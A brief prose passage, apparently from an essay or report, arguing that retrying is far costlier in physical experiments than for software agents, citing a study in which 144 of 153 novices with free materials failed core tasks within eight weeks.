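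Retrying is also slower and more expensive in physical work. An agent can repeat a failed command in seconds for a few cents, whereas a failed experiment can waste days of work and materials that are hard to replace. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices free materials and unlimited attempts, and 144 of them still did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks.
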